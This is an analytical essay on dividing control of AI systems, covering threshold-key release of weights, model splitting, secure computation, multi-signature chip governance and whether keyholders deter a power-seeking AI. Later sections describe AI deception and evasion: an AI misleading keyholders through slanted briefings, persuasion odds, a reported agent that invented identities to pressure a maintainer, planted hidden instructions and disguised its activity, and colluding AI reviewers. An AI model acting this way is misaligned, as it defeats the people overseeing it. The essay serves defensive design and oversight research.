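Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk, but a processor has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing also protects them while the model runs. It uses a trusted execution environment, which the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer so that even the machine's administrator can't read the memory inside it. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's recent AI chips extend this protection to weights in the chip's memory and on the links between chips.

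The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses attestations to send an encrypted model to a computer its owner doesn't control. In that design the model's owner decides alone, but several keyholders could share the decision as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, splits the decryption key among three keyholders with Shamir's scheme, so that any two can rebuild it, and destroys the original key.
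2. The secure hardware starts up, creates a new pair of keys, and sends the keyholders its public key with an attestation.
3. Each keyholder checks the chipmaker's signature and compares the software's fingerprint with the version they have approved.
4. Two keyholders encrypt their shares with the hardware's public key and send them.
5. The hardware rebuilds the key, decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the model.

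After the fifth step, the keyholders have no further control unless the approved software gives them some. The software should therefore erase the key after a fixed time, such as a day, and block any export of the weights.

Models can answer queries inside secure hardware fast enough for everyday use. In tests for *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) took two to three seconds per query. Training is harder to protect. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that protecting it would require larger changes to infrastructure and make models harder to debug.

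The keyholders can't see inside the hardware, so they rely on the chipmaker's signature. *Tessera* (2026) proposes a design for smaller devices in which the manufacturer generates or injects each device's secret key. A manufacturer that kept copies of these keys could imitate an approved device, and honest keyholders would send their shares to the impostor. Outsiders can't fully rule out other hidden weaknesses either. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, found that part of the start-up sequence remains opaque because it happens inside the chip.

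The data centre's operator is another weak point, because they can physically tamper with the machines. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted attestation keys from Intel's secure hardware by tapping the connection to a server's memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000. An operator with a stolen attestation key can make an ordinary computer look like an approved one. If the keyholders then consent to a single use of the model, the operator can copy it.

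### Splitting the model between two parties

The owners can avoid relying on a single machine by never bringing the weights together. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) asked in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* whether two parties could train a model jointly so that each had to consent to every use of it.

In one example, Alice holds the first layer of a neural network and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the results, called activations, to Bob, who completes the calculation. During training, Bob also sends back the information Alice needs to adjust her layer. If either refuses to take part, the model stops working.

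Bob could get around Alice's veto by training a replacement for her layer. Martic and colleagues called this the "model completion problem". They assumed that the attacker had all the training data and every part of the model except the missing one, and they measured the difficulty as

hardness = cost of retraining to a given performance ÷ cost of first reaching that performance.

The retraining cost is the cost of the cheapest available method. A hardness of 1 means holding the rest of the model saves the attacker nothing, while 0.1 means it saves 90% of the cost.

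To estimate this, they trained several networks, reset one part of each to random values and counted the training steps needed to recover. Two of the networks, AlexNet and ResNet50, classified photographs. The others learned through reinforcement learning to play video games or complete tasks in a simulated 3D world. Both classifiers needed about 40% of their original training to recover fully, but they often regained most of their performance much sooner.

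The size of the missing part made little difference. Two versions of AlexNet that differed about tenfold in parameter count were similarly hard to complete, so Alice may not need to hold half the model to have a useful veto. The location of the missing part mattered more in some networks. In one game-playing system, the early layers were harder to replace than the later layers, which depend on them.

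The missing layer was generally harder to recover in game-playing systems than in photograph classifiers, because a system without the layer plays too badly to generate the good examples it needs to learn from. Recovery was much easier when the attacker had a record of the original system's play, so Alice would need to keep such records from Bob too.

ResNet50 regained partial performance more easily than AlexNet, probably because its skip connections, which carry information past some layers, spread what the network has learned more widely. Modern language models also have skip connections, so they may be relatively easy to complete too, although the 2018 experiments did not include any language models.

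The 40% figure is an upper limit, because Martic and colleagues tried only a few ways of retraining. If it held for GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million to train, a replacement part would cost at most about $31 million. A government or a large company could afford that. Bob might pay much less if he had saved the activations Alice sent him, since he could train a new layer to reproduce them. Alice therefore has to trust that Bob can't afford to replace her, or won't try.

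Decentralised training does not necessarily divide control. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on computers across three continents, but each site had a full copy of the weights. Dividing the layers among sites is closer to Alice and Bob's arrangement, and it has become more practical. In 2025 Pluralis Research reported training billion-parameter models this way over internet connections as slow as 80 megabits per second, by compressing the data that passes between layers. Faster communication makes it easier to split a model, but it doesn't make a missing part harder to replace.

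### Calculating with secret shares

Secure multi-party computation prevents Bob's attack by giving each party a random-looking share of every weight instead of complete layers. To multiply a secret weight by a known input, each party multiplies its own share by the input, and they combine only the results, so neither learns the weight. Keyholders produce a threshold signature in much the same way. But a language model also multiplies secret numbers by each other and applies more complicated functions, and these steps require the parties to exchange messages. The model repeats such steps many times for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces.

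Running a divided model is very slow. *From Models to Services*, a November 2026 review, reports that a system called PUMA was the first to test a model with 7 billion parameters, and took about five minutes per token with three parties. At that rate, an answer of 500 tokens, or perhaps 375 words, would take about 42 hours. Most tests use models no larger than BERT, a 2018 language model whose larger version has about 340 million parameters.

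*FuseFSS* (2026) processed a short text on the larger BERT in about a quarter less time than the previous leading system of its type. *ENSI* (2025) ran a 700-million-parameter model on texts of 2,048 tokens using homomorphic encryption, a related method of calculating directly on encrypted numbers. Several owners could share the decryption key for such a system. These improvements are small compared with the gap between five minutes per token and a few seconds per answer in secure hardware.

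Adding owners slows the calculation further. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to four raised the time to run one very small model from about 0.47 to 1.81 seconds, even without network delays.

Multi-party computation gives each necessary party a veto over every answer, but PUMA's guarantee assumes that the parties follow the procedure. If enough of them collude, they can also combine their shares to recover the weights. If the system hides the questions as well as the weights, the owners consent without knowing what users are asking the model to do.

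### Chips with shared rules

Governments could share control over what advanced AI chips may do, instead of sharing one model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this idea called FlexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", and everything going in or out would pass through that processor. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

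The guarantee processor could provide signed evidence of what the chip had done, or it could block calculations that broke a rule. Possible rules include:

- a limit on the computing power that goes into training one model
- safety tests during training, with a halt if the model becomes too capable
- permission to run a model only on approved chips with its safeguards in place
- approval from several governments before a large training run

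Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a similar control for a training run that several parties share. The chips would start only after every party had cryptographically approved the work. But a chip can't enforce a rule about the user's purpose, because the same calculation can find a software flaw whether the user intends to repair it or exploit it.

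The power to change a chip's rules could belong to its owner, one government or a group of states. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, focus on a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, who would all have to sign each change. Smaller states could jointly act as one approver. The manufacturer would install the approvers' public keys when assembling the device.

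*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a short program that accepts an update if at least k of n listed signers have validly signed it. The program ignores signatures from anyone not on the list and counts each signer only once. If the signers are states, each state would also need to require several officials to approve its signature, so that no single official could sign for the whole country.

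No complete FlexHEG device exists yet, though the blog post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that developers demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says that chips that reliably measure their own computing for regulators still need research and development. It cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would take 18 months to four years to develop these chips, and that deploying them widely would take another four years.

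*Technical Options* is more optimistic, suggesting that an outside project costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a working version, with deployment in two to four years if it fits easily into existing hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to five years for chips that need a valid signature before each job.

### Two states and an international body

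Suppose State A, State B and an international agency each hold one signing key, and the chips accept new rules signed by any two of the three.

| Who signs | What they could do | Who loses the vote |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Raise the limit on training runs despite the agency's safety warning | The agency |
| A and the agency | Slow down a type of chip used mainly in B | State B |
| B and the agency | Forbid a training run that A wants | State A |

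No party can change the rules alone, and it takes two to block a change. When the states disagree, the agency decides. If State A secretly controls the agency's key, it has the two signatures needed to govern everyone's chips, so the agency's independence matters more than one would expect from its single vote.

A party that is outvoted once could also lose its vote on every later update. In the FlexHEG design, an update can change who may sign future updates and how many signatures they need. State A and the agency could therefore sign an update that removes State B's key. *Technical Options* would allow different thresholds for different kinds of update, so two signatures could be enough to adjust a training limit, while changing the signatories or thresholds would require all three.

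Under 3-of-3, no pair can overrule the third party, but any one party can block a change. Suppose each would independently support a sensible new rule 80% of the time and a harmful one 10% of the time:

| | Sensible rule passes | Harmful rule passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-3 | 51.2% | 0.1% |

The percentages are invented, and rival states would not decide independently. Still, the choice depends on whether the parties fear a bad rule more than having no new rule when they need one. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a veto, because without one the other states could collude against them.

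A veto becomes more dangerous if the rules expire. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each update might last about three months, so that chip owners can't avoid later changes. If the parties didn't agree on a new one, all the chips would lock. Under 3-of-3, State A could threaten to block the new update unless the others made concessions. The threat would be especially strong if A had secretly found a way to keep its own chips running.

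To prevent this, the system could require fewer signatures to extend the existing rules than to adopt new ones. If one signature were enough for an extension, State A could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones on its own chips. Requiring three signatures for new rules and two for an extension is probably the best compromise in this example. No party could then change the rules or shut down the chips alone, though any two could still refuse an extension to put pressure on the third.

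The chips could also fall back on a permanent set of basic permissions, such as running small models, which would make a deadlock less damaging. Aarne and Petrie consider this technically very hard, and nobody could reliably correct a mistake in those permissions later.

### Cost, tampering and computers outside the scheme

The guarantee processor would have to inspect data without slowing the chip too much, and Ansari found no published figure for the slowdown. Cryptographic proofs could in theory replace some of the hardware, but IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls them "egregiously expensive" for AI.

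Physical protection is also difficult because the enclosure must keep probes out but let as much as 1,200 watts of heat escape from each chip. Secure enclosures already protect some devices that store cryptographic keys. *Technical Options* counts four such devices with the highest rating under the relevant US standard. None of the four has been publicly broken, though an older IBM device has. It is unclear whether the four would withstand an attack by a state.

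The number of chips an attacker must compromise depends on the attacker's aim. Secretly training a powerful model would require many, but extracting a finished model might require only one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors examine a random one in 1,000 new devices in detail. If a manufacturer had sabotaged 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have about a 63% chance of examining at least one of them. If it had sabotaged only one, the chance would be 0.1%. Random inspection is therefore much better at exposing preparations for a forbidden training run than at preventing the theft of a model.

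Ansari thinks governments should aim for evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than chips that nobody can open. That is reasonable for a violation that takes months, because other states have time to respond. But if someone has already copied the weights, discovering a broken seal does not get them back.

FlexHEG also cannot control a model whose weights are already public if people run it on ordinary chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that older chips would keep working for years with limited or no guarantees. Petrie and colleagues accept that their scheme could govern only the models that need the most computing power. A state that can manufacture its own chips could leave the scheme gradually by producing unrestricted ones, though the other states would have time to notice.

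Aarne and Petrie themselves think an agreement might be more stable if the chips only proved what they had done, without enforcing shared rules. A state that secretly defeated the enforcement on its own chips could refuse to sign any change that would free the others from the rules. If the chips only provided evidence, the other states could respond once they detected a violation. But those states would no longer have a veto, because a state willing to be caught could start a forbidden training run without anyone's signature.

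## Whether divided human authority restrains the AI itself

An AI system that pursued its own aims might be as motivated as a corrupt official to do something forbidden. A two-person rule could stop it if the keyholders refused its request, or deter it from trying if it expected them to refuse. Such deterrence only works if the system has something to lose and can't get what it wants without the keyholders.

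### When an attempt is worth the risk

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that highly capable AI agents with bad objectives would plausibly have reasons to seek power over humans, because power is useful for almost any goal. In a later essay, he wrote that he had left this idea too vague. A system with some reason to seek power may have better reasons not to. It would compare its best way of seizing power with its best way of complying, and its choice would depend on its chance of success, how much it values the power, how much it dislikes the means of getting it, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it is with complying.

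His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and has a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million. If she likes her job, hates lying and fears prison, she has more to lose than to gain and stays honest.

A simple version of the comparison needs two numbers. Let G be how much better success is than complying, and L how much worse failure is than complying. If p is the chance of success, an attempt is worthwhile only when

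p × G > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L ÷ (G + L).

Suppose a system has modest goals that complying already mostly satisfies. Complying is worth 9 to it, a successful seizure of control 10, and a failed attempt 0. Its gain from success (G) is then 1 and its loss from failure (L) is 9, so it should attempt a seizure only if its chance of success is above 90%. Suppose also that it has a 94% chance of persuading any one keyholder.

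| Whose consent it needs | Chance of success | Average gain or loss from trying |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 94% | +0.40 |
| Two who respond independently | 88.4% | −0.16 |
| Two who always respond identically | 94% | +0.40 |
| Three who respond independently | 83.1% | −0.69 |

The second keyholder deters the AI only if the two keyholders respond independently. Even occasional matching responses can defeat the deterrent. If the keyholders respond identically on three occasions in ten and independently on the rest, the chance of success is back above 90%. This is common-cause failure again, with the AI system as the cause.

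The example also depends on the choice of 94%. With a 90% bar, a second keyholder changes the system's decision only if the system could persuade each keyholder between 90% and about 95% of the time. Below that range, one keyholder is enough to deter the system, and above it, two are too few. A second keyholder still makes success less likely in every case.

More ambitious systems are harder to deter. If complying is worth 5 to the system instead of 9, its chance of success must be below 50% to deter it, which would take 12 independent keyholders. If complying is worth 0.1, its chance must be below 1%, which would take 75.

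The argument also assumes that the system plans ahead and judges its chances well. The earlier essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* explicitly assumes that the AI's estimate is reasonably accurate. An overconfident system that estimates its chance of success at 95% when it is really 88.4% will still make the attempt, and the keyholders will have to stop it by refusing.

### A system with nothing to lose

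An AI system that expects to lose everything anyway has little to lose by failing. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that a capable system whose goals differ from its owner's will normally be in this position. The law treats the system as property, and the owner profits by switching it off or retraining it once a better-behaved replacement is available. A system capable of strategic reasoning would foresee this. Threatening to punish it then adds no deterrence, because nobody can make it worse off than it already expects to be.

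In the example, complying would then be worth 0 instead of 9. L would also be 0, so the bar would fall to 0%, and any chance of success would justify an attempt. Keyholders could still refuse, but adding more of them would not discourage the system from trying.

Salib and Goldstein describe conflict between humans and AI systems as a game in which each side chooses whether to attack the other or leave it alone. Attacks by humans include shutting the system down or retraining it.

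- If neither attacks, each side gets 3,000.
- If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0.
- If both attack, each gets 1,000.

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, and each ends up with a third of what it would have had under peace. The numbers are invented, and Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation better.

Divided authority could change the AI system's payoffs in this game. If the system needed several people's cooperation, a surprise attack might be worth only 2,500 to it, and it would prefer peace as long as it expected humans to keep the peace. But humans would still get 5,000 by attacking first. If the system expected them to attack, it would get nothing by waiting, so it would fight if fighting was worth anything.

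Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, so that both humans and AI systems would gain more from continued trade than from conflict. This is a much larger change than a two-person rule, and it carries its own risks. But they have identified a weakness in relying on deterrence, because keyholders can deter a system only if its owner gives it something worth keeping.

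Deterrence also applies only to systems of moderate power. Humans can switch off a weaker system, while a much stronger one might run no real risk by attacking. Carlsmith similarly thinks the case for expecting AI systems to seize power is clearest when they could do so easily and by many routes. He finds it much less clear that an attempt would be rational for systems without that advantage.

For a system between these extremes, a refusal needs to have consequences. Suppose the system can persuade each of two independent keyholders 94% of the time. If it can return with a new argument after a refusal, and each attempt is a fresh start, it has a 98.6% chance of persuading both keyholders on the same attempt within two tries. A keyholder who refuses should therefore report the request, and the developer should suspend the system's access until somebody has investigated.

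### How persuasive AI systems are

The figure of 94% is invented, but a large study gives some idea of how well current systems persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people recruited online. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

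The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points compared with the control group. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but raised agreement by only 8.3 points. After about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, 43 of them raised agreement by 9.7 points.

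In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI system gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave 7 pence more.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

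Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A keyholder's feeling that a system is being honest is therefore weak evidence that it is.

### From survey participants to keyholders

A 13-point shift in someone's opinion is very different from a 94% chance of getting a signature. The share of people who changed sides is a closer comparison. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. If keyholders gave in 48% of the time, one would be enough to deter the modest system in the example, and two independent keyholders would both give in about 23% of the time.

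Trained keyholders should be harder to persuade than people taking a paid survey. They know the request comes from an AI system, and their job is to refuse bad requests. They can also take a day to check the facts, and they may lose their jobs if they get it wrong. But knowledge may give them only limited protection. The AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

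Some conditions would favour the AI system more than those in the experiment did. It might work with a keyholder every day for a year and learn which arguments succeed. The request might also concern a technical question that the keyholder can't judge. Hackenburg and colleagues studied conversations between strangers and note that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective.

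Choosing keyholders from different backgrounds may not make their responses independent. The AI systems kept a statistically significant advantage over humans in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups that the researchers compared. These results are averages, so they don't show whether an argument that persuades one keyholder will also persuade a colleague. But a system that finds an effective argument can use it on both keyholders, and in the example it needs them to respond identically only three times in ten.

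The experiment suggests some practical rules. A developer could require the system to submit one short written request and forbid it to discuss the request with the keyholders. That would remove the advantage it gets from producing more text, although an AI system held to human length and speed was still about as persuasive as the coached elite debaters. Each keyholder should also decide before hearing the other's answer, so that the system can't use one person's consent to persuade the other.

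A waiting period might also help. When the researchers contacted participants again, a median of ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They did not test whether the effect fades within a day or a week, and most approvals could not be delayed longer than that.

### When the system writes the briefing

A system that prepares the keyholders' briefings may be able to get their approval by leaving out information, without having to persuade anybody. Suppose a system submits a request to copy itself to a new data centre, and both the company's head of security and an outside expert whom the company can't dismiss must approve it. The two never speak to each other, but both rely on the system's own summary of its test results. If the system leaves out one failed test, it can mislead both of them at once. Adding eight more people who read the same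 summary would hardly reduce its chance of success.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that AI companies increasingly use their models to build and monitor the next ones. It warns that a model could alter figures, hide inconvenient results or steer researchers towards false leads. Small changes are hard to catch in research, where nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Even an honest mistake by the model can lead two people to wrongly approve something if they rely on the same briefing, and automation bias makes it less likely that either will check.

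The best protection is for at least one keyholder to work from the original records. If that keyholder catches half of all false briefings, the system's chance of success can't exceed 50%, even if the other keyholder believes everything, and that is far below the 90% the modest system needs.

No keyholder can read everything, but random checks may be enough. Suppose a briefing makes 20 claims, one of which is false, and a keyholder checks five at random against the original records. She has a 25% chance of checking the false claim. If she would recognise the error, the system can deceive her at most 75% of the time, so the modest system should not try. This works only if the records reach her by a route the system can't alter and the system doesn't know in advance which claims she will check.

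### Acts that need nobody's consent

In Carlsmith's framework, the system weighs compliance against its best route to power, which may not go through the keyholders. Suppose it could get two keyholders' signatures 88.4% of the time, but could break into a server 92% of the time. The modest system would break into the server. Adding a third keyholder would lower its chance of getting all the signatures to 83.1%, but it would still choose the server.

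Dividing authority among several people cannot prevent an AI system from doing something it is able to do without their approval. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without authorisation.

Splitting the key that decrypts a model's weights closes one such route, but the developer also has to find the others. Finding them is harder with an AI system than with a human insider, because the system may search for a way around a restriction much faster and more persistently.

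### The maintainer who refused

A human refusal stopped an AI agent during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them.

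In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts. The agent invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Scientific American reported that AISI had found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

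The maintainer was a real keyholder for this change because the agent needed the maintainer's approval, and the maintainer could examine the code as well as the agent's account of it. The invented supporters could argue for the change but not approve it. If the project had accepted approvals from any two accounts, the agent could have supplied both itself.

The maintainer's refusal is good evidence that a person can resist pressure from an advanced AI agent, but it is only one case. If the agent could persuade maintainers 94% of the time, a refusal would have had only a 6% chance, so this one is evidence against a success rate that high for this kind of request. A less careful maintainer might still have approved the code. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

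The need for approval did not deter the agent from trying. When somebody publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. Being refused apparently had few consequences for it, and it may not have weighed the risks as the payoff argument assumes. AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete the exercise, and can't yet say when it understood that its actions affected real people.

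AISI also suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. If so, a two-person rule that often blocks legitimate work could encourage a system to look for a way around it. Developers should therefore give their agents an approved way to report that they can't finish a task.

### A second AI as keyholder

An AI reviewer could respond in seconds and examine every request equally thoroughly at any hour, which is a major advantage when AI agents produce far more work than people can read. Carlsmith points out that tasks such as looking for hidden flaws in code or judging whether an action is suspicious don't seem to need long-term goals. A developer could therefore use a narrow system with little reason to seek power. The developer could also choose a model from another company, which is more likely to remain trustworthy if that company trained it by different methods.

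The main objection is that the reviewer may share the flaws of the system it reviews, as a second copy of the same model would. Carlsmith expects different generations of a model to share some flaws too, and even models from different companies if the companies use similar training techniques.

The two systems could also collude. Carlsmith describes an AI monitor that recognises a dangerous action and approves it anyway. The two systems might not need to communicate if each can predict what the other will do. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Those agents shared a task, so the tests don't show that a reviewer with a different job would cooperate.

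AI reviewers may also be vulnerable to attacks that wouldn't work on a person. The AISI agent planted hidden instructions where it expected AI coding tools to read and follow them, while a human maintainer would have seen only odd text.

These objections matter most if the AI reviewer replaces a human keyholder. Suppose the system can persuade each human 94% of the time, and the reviewer wrongly approves 20% of bad requests. Replacing one of two humans with the reviewer lowers the system's chance of success from 88.4% to 18.8% (0.94 × 0.20). But if the reviewer colludes, the system only has to persuade the remaining human, and its chance rises to 94%, enough for even the modest system to act. The system might also know when the reviewer will collude and wait until then.

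It would be safer to keep both humans and require the AI reviewer's approval as well. The chance of success is then 17.7% if the reviewer is honest and 88.4% if it colludes, both below the 90% bar. The humans should record their decisions before they see the reviewer's, or they may start to rely on it. Switching a system off should not require the reviewer's approval.
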